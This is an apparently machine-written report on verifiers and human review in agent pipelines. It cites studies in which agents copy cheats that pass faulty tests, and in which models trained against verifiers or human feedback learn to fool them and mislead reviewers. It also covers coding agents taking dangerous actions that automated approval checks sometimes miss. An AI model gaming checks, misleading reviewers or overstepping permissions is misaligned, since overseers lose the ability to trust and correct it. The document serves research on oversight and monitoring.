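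A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the faulty test, and rejection gave only weak protection against copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Agents then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 (34%) cheated anyway. This experiment seems to have had no comparison group of agents who weren't shown a cheat, so it's unclear how many would have cheated without seeing one. In another experiment, agents saw a note saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater, but this reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

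These rates may be much lower in ordinary chains, where a model can usually pass without cheating. They also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

If a gate in a chain lets one cheat through, later agents may copy it, and the same gate will probably accept the copies too. Steps in a chain usually differ, so the closest evidence is how Vaid's agents behaved on a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each step with a fresh agent and only the material it needs therefore seems safer than passing along the full history.

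The timing of labels also matters. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record labelled it as accepted. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. If an audit later finds that a gate passed a cheat, correcting the record probably isn't enough, and the developer should rerun the later steps without the cheat.

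### Counter-measures

A developer should use one verifier only for evaluation, not for training or selection. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising even on validation data, while the agents' success rate peaked and then fell. Testing on new tasks with the same verifier would have missed the problem. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't help, because all their scores kept rising. The separate verifier should use different evidence, such as hidden tests or the source documents. A stronger judge alone may not be enough, because Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained against one judge produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

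People should also rate fresh output during training, because the verifier's error rates change. The same survey describes a study of medical answers in which a weak judge credited the model with meeting more and more criteria as training went on. The share of this new credit that was wrong grew from 39% to 65%.

Program checks are less easily swayed by wording, but Vaid's agents cheated a program, so the check has to test the right thing and be out of the agent's reach. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, securing the programs that grade tool-using agents cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. An accurate check can help even if it takes too many resources to use every time. When Egashira and colleagues used an accurate checker at every tenth training step, models that would otherwise have stopped improving kept learning, but more slowly. Preventing the collapse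 caused by "python" required an accurate check at every second step.

Retraining a verifier on answers it wrongly accepted works for a while. In one experiment from the survey, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained verifiers accepted 9–31% of the time, so a developer would have to repeat the process.

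The developer can also limit how hard the model optimises against the verifier, by generating fewer candidates or by stopping training when the separate verifier's scores level off. Rao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers selected from either 2 or 16 attempts per problem. Sixteen attempts produced about three times as many training examples, but the model's average score was 20.7, compared with 21.7 for two attempts. *From Curiosity to Caution* tested a more cautious way of choosing among candidates, and quality kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

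The evidence for all these measures is still limited. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models. A developer who can use only one safeguard should probably choose the separate verifier, because they can't tell from a rising pass rate alone whether the work is improving or the model is getting better at passing the check.

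## Live human review: what people miss and which steps to send them

When a chain sends a step to a person, that person's decision is usually final. But people also accept wrong work, and they are more likely to do so in live review than in careful rating. This is because a live reviewer often has other work to finish, sees only what the chain displays, and has a few minutes at most.

### When the process looks reasonable

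*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its plan, a description of each action and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed the results. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log,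 but the cart contained two.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using summaries that the researchers had made by hand. Each summary was either a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text linked to screenshots, or a checklist of requirements for the answer with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Participants saw each kind of summary with a different set of tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

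The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". For the aquarium question, a sensible plan is to look up the prices of both kinds of ticket, multiply and subtract. The plan is the same whether the agent found the child's price or made it up, so reviewers can't judge that number by checking the plan. The full record shows the estimate, but participants found it too long and repetitive to read closely.

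For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, at about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers with the new display. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

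The new display seemed to save time. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the old one, although the study was so small that this difference could be chance. But when participants missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed. The researchers placed the ticks according to the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Basing the ticks on a separate check of the evidence would be safer.

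The participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves. This may have hidden a real difference between the displays, and few people would make that effort in everyday work.

### Silent and visible defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it had a visible defect, which failed the checks and was pointed out in a comment. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

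Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). They readily noticed the visible ones and couldn't move on until the checks passed, but the paper gives no single detection rate for visible defects.

In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost the same whether they fixed the defect (4.30 in the first three tasks and 4.22 in the last three) or didn't (4.12 and 3.94). A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which approved steps need a second look. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though some of the extra time went into making the repair.

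Most participants did try to check the code. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a targeted check. They most often missed defects because they relied on generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, people had such evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant.

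The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in a task about overlapping class times. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference.

Attention also seemed to depend on what people had just seen. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of that. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that people relax when the work looks fine. Someone who reviews every step of a chain that is 98% correct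 will see about 49 correct steps for each wrong one.

Training can make wrong answers harder for people to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgments of a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on human preferences. Reviewers had between 3 and 10 minutes per answer. After training, the rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems, but the model got no better at either task. This resembles what happens when a developer trains a model against a verifier, except that here the target is people's judgments. The models tested are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

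### Approval fatigue

Coding agents often ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

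Anthropic published these results to support replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and developers may be more careful when their own files are at risk. The drop over a session could partly reflect who was answering the later requests, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

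Some requests also don't contain enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports were in both groups). A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, which even an attentive user can't know without opening it.

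In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code afterwards can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents skipped close review more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and also skip close review more often.

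*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. A verifier trained on approvals as step labels would therefore learn partly from steps that people approved without really judging them.

### Sending the right steps to a person

A developer can save reviewers' attention by using the verifier to select most of the steps they see. The basic rule is to send them every step that the verifier rejects or scores with low confidence, plus a random sample of the steps it accepts.

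Suppose a chain produces 1,000 steps, of which 100 are wrong. The verifier accepts 95% of correct steps (*T* = 0.95) and 30% of wrong ones (*F* = 0.30), rates that the developer has estimated from an audit. It rejects 45 of the 900 correct steps and 70 of the 100 wrong ones, so 115 steps go to review. If the reviewer catches 80% of the 70 wrong steps, 56 get fixed and 14 don't. The reviewer never sees the 30 wrong steps that the verifier accepted, so 44 wrong steps remain in all.

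The table compares this with other ways of choosing steps. It assumes that the reviewer always catches 80% of the wrong steps they see, approves all the correct ones, and repairs errors properly. The third row also assumes that half of the 30 wrongly accepted steps are among the 100 accepted steps with the lowest scores.

| Steps sent to a person | Steps reviewed | Wrong steps among them | Wrong steps left |
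|---|---|---|---|
| All rejected steps | 115 | 70 | 44 |
| Rejected steps and 50 random accepted ones | 165 | about 72 | about 43 |
| Rejected steps and the 100 least certain accepted ones | 215 | 85 | 32 |
| All 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

If the reviewer catches 80% of errors either way, reviewing every step leaves fewer errors than reviewing only the 115 rejected steps. But it takes almost nine times as many reviews, and the catch rate would probably fall. Below 56%, reviewing every step would leave more errors than reviewing only the rejected steps at 80%. At 39%, the rate at which participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed silent defects, it would leave 61 errors.

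The random sample catches only one or two errors here. It is still useful because the verifier accepts some wrong steps with high confidence, and these never appear among the uncertain ones. With a sample of 50, the reviewer would find at least one such error about three times in four. If several samples contain the same kind of error, the developer has found a blind spot in the verifier and can look for that kind of error among all the accepted steps.

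How much review is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a review takes five minutes. A rejected step has a 61% chance of being wrong (70 of 115), and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, so reviewing it is worthwhile if an uncaught error would do more harm than the loss of about 10 minutes of the reviewer's time. For an accepted step, which has a 3.4% chance of being wrong (30 of 885), the error would have to do more harm than the loss of about three hours. Wrongly making a large payment or deleting a customer's records can easily do that much harm, so such actions can be worth reviewing even when the verifier has accepted them.

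As in an audit, the reviewer shouldn't know which steps the verifier accepted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation. The reviewer can then see the verifier's explanation, because a model's critique can help people find errors they missed. In the filing pipeline, the reviewer might first see the extracted debt figure beside the balance sheet, with both years' columns visible, and be asked which year the figure comes from.

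### Setting the cut-off and testing it

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a method for deciding how much of an agent's work people need to review. They developed it at Scale AI and tested it on 16 agents and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated how confident it was. The system accepts answers above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a person.

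If the system accepts a share *c* of the answers, a share *a* of these are right, and people get a share *h* of the others right, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is

*R* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

The researchers wanted this to be at least 76%. They split the questions at random into two sets of 375 and chose the cut-off on the first set. To allow for luck, they considered only cut-offs with an estimated accuracy of at least 81% on that set, and took the one that needed the fewest reviews. They then applied it unchanged to the second set. An agent qualified only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for *R* was still at least 76%.

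Across a range of targets, 95% of the cut-offs chosen with the extra five points qualified on the second set, compared with 46% of those chosen to meet the target itself. A developer who picks the cut-off that looks best on one set of steps will often find that it does worse on the next.

Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own but needed different amounts of review:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
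|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review (first set) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of the answers accepted without review | about 78% | about 84% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest human accuracy at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The difference comes from how well each agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across the 16 agents, this ability had almost no correlation with accuracy.

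Chatrath and colleagues didn't have people review the answers, though. They assumed that a person would get 90% of them right, however hard they were. This may be too high, because the answers sent to review are likely to be harder than average. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, people judged 73–77% of answers correctly. That was a different task, and the reviewers weren't clinicians, but if reviewers were right 77% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify and GPT-5.4 wouldn't. The 90% assumption also means that no cut-off could raise accuracy above 90%. To reach 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its answers to a person.

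A comparison at a single target can also mislead, because many agents state only a few different levels of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and it could meet the target only by sending every answer to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to which answers were right. But Qwen had to send 61.9% of its answers for review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its available cut-offs took it well past the target. With only 10.9% of its answers reviewed, GLM-5.2 had an estimated accuracy of 76.2%, but it didn't qualify because its interval went down to 72.5%.

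In a chain with a verifier, the verifier's score could replace the agent's stated confidence, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same. However, the developer should measure the reviewers' accuracy on the steps they receive.

### Letting a model handle routine approvals

OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced most permission requests in their coding agents with checks by a model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a separate agent called Auto-review approves or refuses it.

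In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user without Auto-review, which approves 713 of them and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stops to ask the user about the other three. Overall, OpenAI reports about 200 times fewer stops for human approval.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of the actions in a sample that users had approved themselves, which suggests that it rarely blocks actions users would approve. This rate doesn't measure safety, since users may have approved some of those actions without reading them. In a separate test on artificial examples, Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked for, such as weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it, and that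 it doesn't review what the agent does inside the sandbox.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's check, auto mode, which works in two stages. A fast filter looks at each action that could do real damage. A slower check then reviews only the actions the filter flags, and reasons before deciding. Neither stage sees the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade the check to approve an action.

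| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so the true miss rate for both stages could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might interpret a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. The user could confirm or deny permission in seconds, so doubts about permission seem a good reason to involve a person.

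The later study with paid testers compared auto mode with people on the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), while the testers refused 143. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers refused six. Having the testers review every command that auto mode let through would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users chose the mode themselves, so they may have used manual approval for different work.

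After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The test supports replacing hurried clicks with a model, but it included no careful reviewers, so it can't show whether a model reviews better than they do.

### Whether agents crowd people out

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to do their work while judging a stream of actions that arrives faster than anyone can read it. As the agent takes over more of the task, they also get less practice at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because it leaves the operator least prepared to step in when the system fails.

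They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use approvals as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports part of this, since training on human preferences led people to accept more wrong answers. But their reviewers weren't tired from using an agent, and the full loop remains a hypothesis.

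Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The little evidence available also shows no adaptation so far. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing silent defects than people who rarely did.

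A more practical reply is that people will pay more attention if they get fewer requests and each one matters. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgment and letting the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews it. They also recommend breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and regular practice without AI. Practice would matter even with very good routing, because a reviewer who sees only the difficult steps may become less familiar with the ordinary ones.

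Several findings support asking for human review less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run something. Plans come up less often and state what the agent intends to do. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they find more errors in plans. Refusals also fall from 17% to 5% over a session, which suggests that frequent requests make review less effective.

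But asking users for approval less often can also remove the requests that matter. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents, assuming that each request makes the user more likely to approve the next one. When the system asked only about amounts of money and new payees, attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.31 per session, and 0.25 of this came from actions that the system no longer asked about. The exact results depend on how quickly the simulated users tire.

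None of these studies gave some reviewers a few well-chosen steps and others a long series of routine ones, then compared how many errors each group caught. A developer could run this test by planting known errors in both kinds of queue and removing any that reviewers miss before the chain uses them. With 40 planted errors in each queue, it would be easy to tell an 80% catch rate from a 40% one. The developer could also use planted errors to track the catch rate over time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break or different work when they start to miss planted errors.
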